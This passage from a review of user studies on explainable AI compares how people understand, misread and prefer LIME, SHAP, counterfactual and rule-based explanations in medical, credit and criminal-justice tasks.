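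The written answers are less open to this objection. After the 12 X-rays, participants described what they thought the model relied on, and the researchers gave points for mentioning opacity or clarity. Participants with LIME or LRP often named organs or regions instead, including the spine, heart and abdomen. The counterfactual group again did better, scoring 0.66 standard deviations above the LIME group and 0.85 above the LRP group. These gaps are smaller but suggest that people had learned something about the model.

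The experiment had no control group that predicted the verdicts without an explanation, so it cannot show whether LIME and LRP helped a little, did nothing or misled people. The LIME group predicted the model's verdicts much less accurately than the counterfactual group, but did not trust the model significantly less.

The researchers trained the program to produce images that the model would classify with near certainty, so that the differences would be obvious to untrained eyes. These counterfactuals therefore altered the X-rays more than was needed to change the classification. In the alien-feeding game, by contrast, players did slightly better with the closest counterfactuals. The two results are compatible, because a more distant counterfactual meal changes several plants at once, whereas a heavily altered X-ray mostly changes one quality by a large amount. Mertes and colleagues think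 medical experts might find such images exaggerated, and they do not expect the advantage to carry over automatically to tasks that depend on where an object is.

### What readers already know about the subject

The experiment in *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) focused on people's knowledge of the subject. In one task, 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 participants predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83 percent of people said they knew more about the first subject. A survey at the start recorded how familiar participants were with the task and with algorithms.

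Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand a model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree, following it when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. For each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then made a final one. The control group saw no explanations. Each of the other groups saw one type: the importance of each feature to the model overall, each feature's contribution to the prediction in that case, similar past cases, or counterfactuals.

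*Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that on the reoffending task, feature contributions met more of these aims than the other types of explanation. Counterfactuals did not seem to help people trust the model to the right degree. On the forest task, many explanations met none of the aims. A longer follow-up, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, added a third experiment and found the same pattern, even when the model was complex.

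This is probably because a contribution is more useful to someone who has an opinion about it. If a chart shows that a defendant's earlier arrests raised the predicted risk, most people can judge whether that is sensible and whether the model gave the arrests too much weight. Few people can judge the effect of elevation on tree species in this way. The online workers in the first LIME experiment could also draw on what they already knew.

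Knowledge may not fully account for the results. The two tasks also used different data and features, and the researchers did not test whether teaching some participants about forests would improve their results. The 83 percent were also judging their own knowledge. People's opinions about crime can be wrong, and an explanation that agrees with a mistaken opinion could make someone too trusting.

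### How useful people say the explanations are

Clinicians know far more about medicine than the public does about crime. For *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic health systems. They recruited them for their clinical roles, not for any training in machine learning. The study's model used 55 features, measured over time, to estimate whether a hospital patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours.

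Everyone saw the same five high-risk patients, each with a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a rule in random order. Participants rated their agreement with statements about each explanation from −2 to +2. This design suits a small sample because each person's ratings can be compared across the three techniques. The attributions came from Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, so the results do not directly concern LIME or SHAP.

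| Average agreement | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| It improved their understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| It increased their trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Attribution's lead was statistically significant on all three statements but was only about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. When participants rated each technique again at the end, the differences on these statements were no longer significant. The gap between attributions and rules in how well people understood the explanation had narrowed, with attributions at 0.85 and rules at 0.82, while counterfactuals were at 0.55.

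The study also had one measure of behaviour. Before seeing any explanation, clinicians ranked the five features they thought best showed the patient was at risk, and they could revise the ranking after each explanation. They changed an average of 0.81 positions after seeing attributions, 0.68 after rules and 0.54 after counterfactuals. These changes measure how much the explanations influenced clinicians, not how well clinicians understood them. A clinician who moves oxygen supply up the list because it has a long bar may have learned something about the patient or may have deferred to the chart.

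Brown and colleagues recommend attributions as the main type of explanation in hospitals, with other types available. The advice is a reasonable guide to what clinicians like, and 18 of the 39 clinicians wanted to see several types together. But the study does not establish that clinicians understood attributions better, because none of them had to predict the model's output or catch a mistake.

People preferred a different technique when they rated explanations of credit risk. In 2024, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues recruited 280 people through Prolific for *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*. Sixty-one percent had a degree. Participants rated their experience with machine learning at 2.92 out of 4 on average, so many did not consider themselves beginners.

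Each participant saw one of three types of explanation. For the refused applicant in the loan example, they would look like this:

- **Plain:** "Because your debt is 12, the prediction is refusal."
- **Counterfactual:** "If your debt had been 8, the prediction would have been approval."
- **Complex counterfactual:** "Even if your income had been 35 and your debt 10, the prediction would still have been refusal."

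The researchers used LIME to choose the features for the plain explanations, but left out its weights. About 75 percent of participants found the counterfactuals understandable, compared with about 70 percent for the other two types. More than half thought the complex counterfactuals had enough detail, compared with about 40 percent for the others.

People found explanations with two features slightly easier to understand than those with three, and explanations with one feature the hardest. About 35 percent thought one feature gave enough detail, compared with 50 percent for two and 60 percent for three. Plain explanations became easier to understand with more features, whereas complex counterfactuals became harder.

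Liedeker and colleagues conclude that medium complexity is a "sweet spot". That fits the ratings, but the study had no questions with right answers, so it cannot show which level of complexity is best for objective comprehension.

### Why the rankings disagree

| Study | Participants | Task | Measure | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Yin | 782 and 561 people in two experiments | Reoffending; forest type | Understanding, awareness of uncertainty, appropriate trust | Feature contributions for reoffending; many types met no aim for forests |
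| Mertes and colleagues | 118 adults, 43 with some AI experience | Pneumonia in X-rays | Predicting the model's verdict | Counterfactual images |
| Delaunay | 280 laypeople | Obesity; reoffending | Ticking the features named in the explanation | Rules, then LIME |
| Liedeker and colleagues | 280 people, many reporting machine learning experience | Credit risk | Self-ratings | Counterfactuals for clarity, complex ones for detail |
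| Brown and colleagues | 39 nurses and physicians | Patients getting worse in hospital | Self-ratings and changes to a ranking | Attributions |

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) attributes conflicting conclusions in the field to inconsistent definitions and methods of evaluation. In these five studies, the choice of question alone could have changed which technique performed best.

In the refused loan example, a researcher who asks only one kind of question largely decides which group will do best, because the techniques give different information. If a quiz asks which feature did more to pull the applicant's score below the baseline, the waterfall plot shows that it was debt, but a counterfactual does not. If the quiz asks what would have been enough for approval, the counterfactual gives the answer, a debt of 8, and neither LIME nor the waterfall plot does. If it asks how many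 points the applicant would gain by cutting debt by one thousand, LIME's slope gives the correct figure of 1.5, which cannot be read from either of the other two.

Delaunay's tick boxes and the ranking task that Brown and colleagues gave to clinicians resemble the first question. In both tasks, participants had to list important features, which is what an attribution provides. The alien-feeding game was closer to the second question, and counterfactuals helped its players.

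The amount of information also varied. Brown and colleagues showed an average of 5.6 features in each attribution, because they added any feature that appeared in the patient's counterfactual or rule. The counterfactuals and rules averaged 3.8. The attributions therefore had more chances to change a clinician's ranking. Liedeker and colleagues instead removed LIME's weights, so their plain explanations contained less information than a normal LIME chart.

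The effect of an explanation's format is hard to separate from the effect of the technique. Delaunay tried to separate them by presenting every technique as both a chart and a text, but this meant using unfamiliar charts for rules and counterfactuals, and changing LIME's usual chart by grouping its smaller bars. The problem is worse with X-rays, because a redrawn lung and a set of highlighted patches differ in both content and appearance. It was easier for Röber and colleagues with house prices. They randomly assigned people to see explanations as sentences, tables or pictures, and found that the small advantage of interval counterfactuals over no explanation remained after adjusting for format.

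## Experiments on what readers wrongly infer

A reader can get every fact in a chart right and still believe something the chart does not support. Most quizzes miss this error because they only ask questions that can be answered from the explanation. In the experiment that compared waterfall plots with bar charts and force plots, most participants answered a question that none of the charts contained enough information to answer. Other researchers have designed whole experiments around such questions.

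### Testing what an explanation leaves open

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test, reported in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, 79 percent of whom reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning. Participants read about a home health system that used measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether a person had a high risk of a chronic disease.

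The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, for half of the participants and a small decision tree for the other half. Both are simple enough for researchers to check every explanation exactly, so inaccurate explanations could not have caused any misreadings. But this also means the study did not test LIME or SHAP.

Everyone saw four explanations, each about a different person and disease:

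- **Feature importance:** a bar chart of how much the model relied on each feature overall. Unlike a SHAP chart, it did not explain one case, and its bars had no plus or minus direction.
- **Decision surface:** a map of how one person's prediction would change if two features changed and the rest stayed the same.
- **Counterfactual:** a sentence telling the person, for example, that a glucose level of 150 together with a BMI of 29 would have led to a low-risk prediction.
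- **The model itself:** the tree, or the equation with a table of its weights.

Participants judged two statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them true or false. For feature importance, the other statement was that a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", because the bars showed how much those features mattered but not whether they raised or lowered it.

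| Explanation | Correct on the settled statement | Correct on the open statement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures are estimates from the paper's regression coefficients. Random guessing among three answers would be right 33 percent of the time, so people did worse than chance on three of the four open statements. Something about the explanations or the statements drew them to a wrong answer rather than just leaving them unsure.

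Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand most easily are also the most misleading. Participants rated the decision surface and feature importance as the easiest to understand, and they did best on questions about what those two stated and worst on questions about what they left open. However, four explanations are few to base a general rule on, and one of them, the model itself, fits the rule badly. Participants found it the hardest to understand but over-interpreted it nearly as often as feature importance. The clear difference was between counterfactuals and the other three explanations. There was also no sign that individuals who understood more of the stated information were worse at recognising what was missing.

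The choice of statement probably mattered too, since each explanation had only one open statement. Most people have heard that a high BMI is bad for health, so they could have called the feature importance statement true without looking at the bars. The comparison between the decision surface and the counterfactual is fairer because, in the decision tree version, both came with the same open statement, that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven features for that person. People were more likely to recognise that this was left open when they saw the counterfactual than when they saw the decision surface.

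With counterfactuals, only about half of the participants correctly judged the information that the explanation did contain. One false statement was that lowering BMI to 29 would be enough on its own, although the explanation gave the combined change in BMI and glucose as the smallest that would work. If the refused loan applicant made the same mistake and changed only their income, they would be refused again. An income of 36 with a debt of 10 scores 38, which is enough for approval, but with the old debt of 12 the score is only 34.4.

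Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On the settled statements, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. The reverse was true on the open statements, although the difference was significant only for feature importance and the model itself. Xuan and colleagues call this overconfidence. Part of it may come from the answer options, because people who choose "cannot infer" are already expressing doubt and may therefore rate their confidence lower. Either way, a hospital could not identify patients who had misread a chart by looking for those who seemed unsure.

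### Asking people to explain the model

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people who read SHAP explanations. People with this illusion think they understand something, such as how a bicycle works, until someone asks them to explain it.

The study ran twice, once with 40 people recruited through a university mailing list, whom a moderator guided over a video call, and once with 107 crowd workers with degrees, who took part alone. Most people in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI. Participants acted as private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. The colour of each cell showed whether that feature of the request had raised or lowered the prediction, and by how much. Participants could also call up new requests or invent an applicant and see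 the model's prediction.

After exploring the table, participants wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, took an eight-question test and saw their results. Six questions tested forward simulation, and the other two asked which of three loan requests had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. The crowd workers also gave a rating at the start, when they had seen only the predictions.

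| Average rating after | With a moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

People with a moderator got 2.85 of the eight questions right on average, and those working alone got 2.66. Guessing would have given 1.86, so both groups learned something from the table, but much less than they thought.

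Having to explain the model made the moderated group less sure that they understood it, as the psychological theory predicts. The crowd workers hardly changed their ratings until they saw their scores. They had spent less than four minutes exploring the table, compared with nearly ten in the moderated group. Asking readers to put an explanation into their own words may expose a misunderstanding only if they make a real effort.

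SHAP may not have caused the whole illusion. The crowd workers already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanation, and their rating rose by less than half a point after they saw the SHAP table. No group did the writing and the test without SHAP, so people who had seen only predictions might have been just as overconfident.

### Liking charts and knowing machine learning

In 2021, Maxwell Szymanski and others reported that lay users preferred visual explanations but often misread them. Szymanski, Conati and colleagues followed this up in *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, which evaluated a visual explanation, a textual one and a combination of the two for health recommendations.

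People trained in machine learning can also misread explanations. Chromik and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and others, in which data scientists and machine learning engineers took visual explanations at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in data and models. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues report that a 2022 study by Dennis Collaris and others found that data scientists' expectations of local feature importance could conflict with the assumptions behind the methods. Someone who knows how to train a model may not know what a SHAP baseline is or how LIME chooses its neighbourhood.

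### How the errors arise

Multiple-choice answers show that people went wrong but not how. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had no formal training in machine learning but had applied for a credit card. Each interview lasted 70 to 90 minutes and concerned one applicant for a higher credit limit. Participants saw a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a set of curves showing how the applicant's score would change as one feature varied. With each explanation, they tried to answer four questions:

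1. Which three features had the biggest impact on the score?
2. Did the current value of a particular feature help or hurt?
3. Would the score rise or fall if that feature increased?
4. What could the applicant change to reach a score of 50?

None of the three explanations can answer all four questions. Participants rarely noticed when an answer was missing. Instead, they assumed something about how the explanation worked and reasoned from that. Their accounts and the other studies point to four mechanisms.

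Four of the nine participants read a feature's contribution in the SHAP chart as the effect of changing that feature. One saw that three features had contributed negatively and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". By this reasoning, the refused loan applicant, whose debt has a bar of −7, should borrow more, but every extra thousand of debt would take another 1.5 points off the score.

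People also made the reverse mistake of treating a change in a counterfactual as a contribution. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones. The nearest counterfactual for the loan changes only debt, so they would conclude that debt mattered most, which happens to match the waterfall plot. But the nearest counterfactual can change income to 45 instead, just because other people's debts are different, and the same readers would then conclude that income mattered most.

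Readers can mistake a pattern in the model for a cause in the world. Suppose the applicant borrows 4 thousand from a brother, off the record, and uses it to pay down the debt the lender can see. The score rises from 32 to 38 and the lender approves the loan, but the applicant is no better able to repay it. The counterfactual was right about the model, but a reader would be wrong to take it as advice on becoming a safer borrower.

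This mistake is more dangerous in medicine. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient whose cholesterol contributes most to a predicted risk of heart attack, and who concludes that lowering cholesterol alone would reduce the risk. The patient assumes that the prediction would fall and that the real risk would fall with it. Experiments in this area mostly test what people infer about predictions and scores, so they show that people often make the first assumption but provide little evidence about the second.

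All nine interviewees wrongly assumed that the curves for one applicant would apply to others. In the loan example, each extra thousand of debt lowers the refused applicant's score by 1.5 points, but it would lower the score of someone with an income of 60 by 3 points.

Chromik and colleagues asked six of their participants to think aloud and saw them build rules from a few striking cases. One rule, that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, ignored other features such as gender. When a case contradicted a rule, some participants judged the AI illogical instead of doubting the rule. Their task was to work out how the whole model behaved, so they had reason to generalise, but they found it hard to tell which patterns would hold.

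Some readers filled gaps in the explanations with common sense. Chromik and colleagues' participants expected applicants with fewer dependents to be a lower risk, and some assumed that a feature's effect always went in the same direction. The readers who treated a near match to an exact counterfactual as good enough were also applying their own rule.

This habit is hard to notice because common sense is often right. Someone told that a debt of 8 would have been enough will naturally assume that a debt of 4 would be better still. That is true for this lender, where a debt of 4 gives a score of 44, but the counterfactual does not establish it. Another model might give low scores to people who have hardly ever borrowed.

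Several of these mechanisms can produce the same wrong answer. For example, the score of the applicant with a debt of 24 falls when income rises. A reader who expects a higher income to help might have misread the negative bar, copied a pattern from another applicant or relied on common sense. Each cause needs a different correction, so a reader's test score alone is a poor guide to redesigning an explanation.

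### Adding a second explanation

One possible remedy is to supply the missing information. Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose complementary explanations, which are pairs chosen so that each covers what readers are likely to get wrong about the other. They consider it impractical to list everything an explanation leaves out, because the list would be long and could overwhelm the reader.

A designer first works out what the main explanation states and what people tend to read into it, then looks for a partner that fills those gaps. The partner should add something new and may give a broader or more detailed view. It should not repeat too much, but it must share enough with the first explanation for readers to connect the two. The paper expresses this balance as

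$$IG(Y,X)=H(Y)-I(X;Y)$$

where *H(Y)* is the amount of intelligible information in the second explanation, *I(X;Y)* is the amount it shares with the first, and *IG(Y,X)* is what it adds. By this standard, rules and counterfactuals overlap too much, while a counterfactual and a chart of overall feature importance have too little in common. A counterfactual and a feature attribution for the same case make a good pair, since one shows what to change and the other shows what counted.

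The formula is more of a checklist than a measurement. The paper suggests estimating the amount of information from, for example, an explanation's length or number of features, but gives no way to calculate the overlap between a chart and a sentence. It also includes no user study.

Even with the recommended pair of explanations, a reader of the loan example could misjudge the effect of cutting the debt. The waterfall plot shows −7 for debt, and the counterfactual shows that a debt of 8 would have been enough. The reader could accept both and still believe that cutting the debt to 8 adds 7 points, when it adds 6, and neither explanation would reveal the mistake.

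The later interviews tested something close to this idea by showing the nine participants all three explanations on one screen, after they had gone through each separately. The screen now held the answers to all four questions, but this did not reliably correct their earlier mistakes. Participants tended to pick a favourite explanation and use it for everything. They took apparent agreement with another explanation as confirmation, and some ignored disagreement. One participant had wrongly ranked the features by the steepness of the curves, then found support for the ranking in the SHAP chart.

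A chatbot that answered questions with suitable explanations did not solve the problem either. One participant still thought that the features in a counterfactual were the important ones, even after reading about feature importance. Another saw that the ranking for the whole model differed from the ranking for the applicant and called it "very confusing". Both had received the right information, but nobody had told them what was wrong with their earlier reasoning.

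### Saying where an explanation stops

Xuan and colleagues therefore designed a different chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. When a user asks a question, it checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer it. If not, it tells the user why, then shows an explanation that can. For example, if someone looking at a SHAP chart asked whether more income would help, the chatbot would tell them that the chart covers only their current income, then show a curve of scores at other incomes. A language model interprets the questions and writes the replies, but the explanations come from SHAP and similar programs.

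The researchers tested the Navigator on 316 people from Prolific, 71 percent of whom reported less than moderate familiarity with AI. Half saw SHAP charts and half saw the curves. Within each half, one group had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. A second group had a chatbot that pointed out when the explanation could not answer a question but did not offer a different explanation. The third group had the full Navigator.

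The chatbot groups practised on two applicants and had to ask the chatbot at least five questions about each. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. Each question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to six of them.

| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limits pointed out | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
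| SHAP, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

These gains are large, and they lasted after the chatbot was removed, at least until the end of a short session. More than three-quarters of the questions people had asked in practice went beyond the explanation on the screen, so the chatbots had many chances to correct them. People also improved on the answerable questions, which they would have got worse at if the corrections had simply taught them to choose "cannot tell" indiscriminately.

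Some of the improvement may come from extra practice, because people in the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those who had only the explanation. Also, no group's chatbot offered a second explanation without pointing out the limits of the first. The researchers left this group out because the approach had failed in the interviews, but nine interviews are weak evidence for omitting it. The experiment shows that pointing out limits helps and that adding a suitable explanation helps further, but not how much the second explanation would help alone.

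When the chatbot only pointed out the limits, people who saw SHAP charts rated the explanation as less detailed than people who saw the same kind of chart alone. The rating recovered with the full Navigator. A company that judged its explanations by customer ratings might therefore remove the warnings that helped people read them correctly.

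## Interviews, preference surveys and eye tracking

Interviews and preference surveys let readers describe what they want from an explanation, whereas experiments score them on questions researchers chose, which may not be the ones readers care about. Eye tracking records which parts of an explanation readers look at. All three methods can show why people ignore an explanation they could have understood, but they are weaker evidence of understanding than experiments. People may prefer a chart and then misread it, as lay users did in the 2021 study by Szymanski and others.

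### Where the criteria come from

Readers' comments on explanations mostly concern clarity, completeness, fit with prior knowledge, usefulness for action, or effort. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists all five, under slightly different names, among a larger set of criteria compiled from research papers on evaluating explanations. The list therefore began as researchers' view of what readers need. Two interview studies show how far non-specialists share that view.

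In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 laypeople about four decisions: buying a house, using a self-driving car, checking the risk of diabetes and preparing for an exam. Participants received cards showing twelve kinds of information an AI system could provide. Eight were explanations, including feature attributions, counterfactual examples, similar cases and decision trees. The other four covered the input, the output, the model's performance and the data behind it. Participants chose and ranked cards for different purposes and commented on them. The cards were mock-ups, so the comments describe first impressions rather than experience with a working system.

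In the second study, *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and one internist in Germany. Eight of the fifteen had never used AI at work. The researchers asked about seven topics from an existing satisfaction questionnaire, including comprehension, completeness and trust. They also recorded criteria that participants raised but the questionnaire did not cover.

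| Criterion | Definition, after Liao and colleagues | How it came up in the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The explanation is easy to understand | Haas and colleagues asked about it |
| Completeness | It covers everything the model uses, or applies to many of its outputs | Haas and colleagues asked about it |
| Fit with prior knowledge | It agrees with what the reader knows about the subject | Heart staff and laypeople raised it themselves |
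| Usefulness for action | It helps the reader decide what to do next | Haas and colleagues asked about it |
| Effort | It gives only what is necessary and does not overwhelm | Heart staff raised the time it takes |

The longer list also includes faithfulness, meaning the explanation is true to how the model works, and novelty, meaning it contains something the reader would not otherwise know. Some criteria conflict, since a complete explanation is unlikely to be short, and one that agrees with everything the reader knows cannot be very new.

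### How priorities change with the purpose

Because of these conflicts, a designer has to know which criteria matter most for a given purpose. Liao and colleagues asked crowd workers and specialists in explainable AI to judge how important each criterion is for particular purposes. The priorities changed with the purpose, and the two groups viewed some criteria differently. The researchers suggest, for example, that an engineer looking for faults needs a faithful explanation, while a layperson getting advice from an AI system may accept a less faithful one if it is shorter.

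Mingels and Penders (2026) found a similar gap in hospitals. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it in their existing routines, while the AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. The sample is too small to represent either profession, but the difference is a reason not to rely on developers' guesses about what doctors want.

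*Invisible Users* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the laypeople in the EUCA study also wanted different things for different purposes. The last column of the table compares what they wanted with what LIME, a waterfall plot or a counterfactual can provide.

| Purpose | What the laypeople wanted | Available from a local explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding how far to trust the model | Its performance, its capabilities and the important features | Only the important features |
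| Checking for bias | Evidence that it works equally well for minority groups | No, since this requires results from many cases |
| Checking safety | Its performance in a range of tests | No |
| Improving their own outcome | Features they can control | Yes, from a counterfactual limited to such features |
| Telling similar cases apart | The exact differences between them | Partly, from a counterfactual |
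| Writing a report | A summary of the key factors in the decision | Yes, from a feature attribution |

On questions of trust, bias and safety, people mainly asked for facts about the model's record. A better-designed chart of one prediction would not supply those facts, though companies often present such charts to build trust.

### Clarity

Haas and colleagues showed participants a prototype that used seven blood values, such as sodium and haemoglobin, to estimate whether a patient with heart failure was about to get worse. Everyone saw the same patient's risk explained by a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactual scenarios and a two-part rule from Anchors, in an order that varied between interviews. The interviewers briefly explained how to read each one.

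| Number of the 15 participants who | SHAP chart | Counterfactuals | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said it helped them understand the prediction | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Commented favourably on completeness | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Said it matched their own judgement | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Saw a way to act on it | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Misunderstood or were unsure about part of it | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Ranked it first | 12 | 1 | 2 |

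These figures count how many people made each kind of comment, so they show what came to mind more reliably than how strongly people felt. The preference for SHAP is still clear. Participants liked its bars and colours, which resembled displays they already used, and one cardiologist said that a bar chart shows what matters much faster than a list of numbers. Haas and colleagues describe two earlier studies, one with ten clinicians and one with eleven, in which SHAP was also the favourite.

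But the favourite chart also confused the most people. Several participants did not understand the axis labels or units at first, and a cardiologist with 25 years of experience admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Haas and colleagues report that a short explanation cleared up the confusion, and that most participants then called the chart intuitive. Few asked for more detail about the values, which the researchers take as a sign that clinicians need practical guidance more than technical instruction.

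That may be true, but people also stop asking questions when they wrongly think they have understood. In the QCancer study, medical students read a note explaining what a SHAP percentage meant, but most still chose the wrong description of it on the next page. Haas and colleagues did not ask a question like this, so it is unclear how much their participants understood after the explanation.

Six participants misread the three counterfactual scenarios as a time series, as though the rows showed one patient's blood values on successive dates. This was a reasonable guess, because hospital tables often list results this way, but it turned a set of imaginary alternatives into a record of a patient getting better. Haas and colleagues recommend clearer labels, and a heading such as "three separate what-if scenarios" might prevent the error.

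The laypeople in the EUCA study thought that feature attributions could show how and why a model reached its decision. They also found it easy to read a line showing how the output changes with one feature, but had difficulty with decision trees and charts of two interacting features. The difficulty with interaction charts makes it harder to explain complex models honestly, because when a simple chart misleads, the reason is often an interaction, like the one between income and debt in the loan example.

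### Completeness

Researchers who call an explanation complete usually mean that it covers everything the model used, while readers often mean that it contains everything they need, including facts the model never used.

The cardiology staff mostly accepted the seven blood values as sufficient, but also wanted to see trends and the normal range for each value. One cardiologist explained that a steep rise can matter more than a single value. Another said that a risk of 83 percent meant little alone, but a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient immediately.

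The missing normal ranges could mislead doctors, because the background cases behind a SHAP bar need not be healthy people. In this study, 95 of the 173 sets of blood results came from patients whose heart failure had worsened. If the chart used those data as its background, a very short bar could mean that a value was typical of seriously ill patients or that the model hardly used it, but a doctor might think the value was healthy. Printing the normal range beside each bar would make that mistake less likely.

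Other medical experts have asked for information about the model itself. *Clinicians’ Voice* (2024) describes a 2019 study of prostate cancer diagnosis in which pathologists wanted to know how cautious the AI tool was and what data its developers had trained it on. The participants in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) wanted to know how good the prediction and the explanation were. They also objected to getting the same types of argument for every case, because they expected a difficult or ambiguous case to need a different explanation from a simple one. LIME and SHAP also produce the same kind of chart for every case.

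How specific an explanation should be is a separate matter. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, studied this with a method from market research called choice-based conjoint analysis. Consumers choose between explanations that differ in several ways at once, and the researchers calculate how much each difference affects the choices. These explanations varied in three ways:

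- **Format:** a ranking of features that counted towards the decision, a ranking that also included features that counted against it, or a counterfactual.
- **Length:** three or six features.
- **Specificity:** detailed features, such as the websites a person had visited, or general ones, such as the categories those websites belonged to.

People wanted specific features in an explanation of a loan decision but general ones in an explanation of an online advert. Ramon and colleagues attribute this to timing, because people think more concretely late in a purchase, when they have already applied for a loan, than early on, when they see an advert. Privacy could also play a part, since a list of the exact websites someone has visited may feel intrusive, while loan applicants have given the lender their income and debts themselves. People who did better on a test of careful reasoning preferred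 specific features more strongly.

### Fit with prior knowledge

Ten of the 15 heart specialists and nurses said that the SHAP chart matched their own judgement. One cardiologist expected NT-proBNP, a substance that rises in the blood when the heart is under strain, to be the most important value and was pleased to find it at the top. The laypeople in the EUCA study also wanted to judge the AI by comparing the features it treated as important with what they already knew.

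People can judge an explanation by which features it mentions, whatever its format. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) collected written responses from 698 participants about several styles of explanation. Three-quarters of them gave reasons based on the properties of the explanation, but 135 responses, or 19 percent, depended on whether it mentioned features the person thought critical or unnecessary. One participant approved of a feature because "there is no other reason that matters". Participants often disliked the use of demographic features.

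That reaction is a reasonable judgment of the model, since people should object if a lender's model relies on race. But when survey respondents rate the explanation, the same objection lowers the score of an explanation that has revealed something important. The counterfactuals that changed a student's race in the law school example would probably score worse than a chart that concealed the model's use of race. Meza Martínez (2023), in *Visual Representation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, notes that research on biased systems has found that explanations can raise trust by making a system seem transparent or lower it by exposing the bias.

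But readers also want more than confirmation of what they already believe. Ten of the 15 heart staff complained that the rule from Anchors, which used only two blood values, was too simple or added little. "I already knew that," said the internist. The SHAP chart also confirmed what most participants expected, but it included the other five values. Agreement on the main point seems to have made them trust the chart, and the remaining bars gave them more to consider.

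Doctors may not look at an explanation when they agree with the prediction. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of HIV care, one clinician said they would open the explanation if the model rated a patient as high risk and they disagreed, but probably wouldn't if they agreed. Laypeople told Jin and colleagues that they might not need an explanation when the AI confirmed their own view. Skipping explanations in these cases saves time, but it means that readers will rarely use them to catch mistakes they share with the model.

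A good explanation might change the mind of someone who disagrees with a model. A senior doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* said that a plausible explanation would be a reason to think again. Another senior doctor, who worked with newborn babies, preferred one method because it "fits with my ground truth", which makes the doctor's existing view the test of the explanation. Both attitudes are sensible in some cases, since either the doctor or the model may be wrong.

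### Usefulness for action

Counterfactuals should do best on this criterion, because they state what would have to change for the decision to be different. Ramon and colleagues found that consumers generally disliked them, although many researchers favour them. The dislike was weaker when the explanation followed a bad outcome, such as a refused loan.

Ramon and colleagues had predicted this from psychology. People tend to prefer information about what happened to information about what did not, which counts against counterfactuals. After a refusal, though, a counterfactual describes how the applicant could have succeeded, and people who have just had bad news want to know how to avoid it. A counterfactual about a decision that went well also gives people little to act on, like the worse meals in the alien-feeding game. Someone who has seen an advert has even less reason to care what would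 have stopped it from appearing.

Laypeople in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* also valued counterfactuals and other comparisons for their practical use, as something they could "apply to my life". Participants in the EUCA study said counterfactuals could suggest improvements, but they wanted to choose the outcome, which features could change, and by how much. Most counterfactual programs make those choices for the user unless the designer adds a way to set them.

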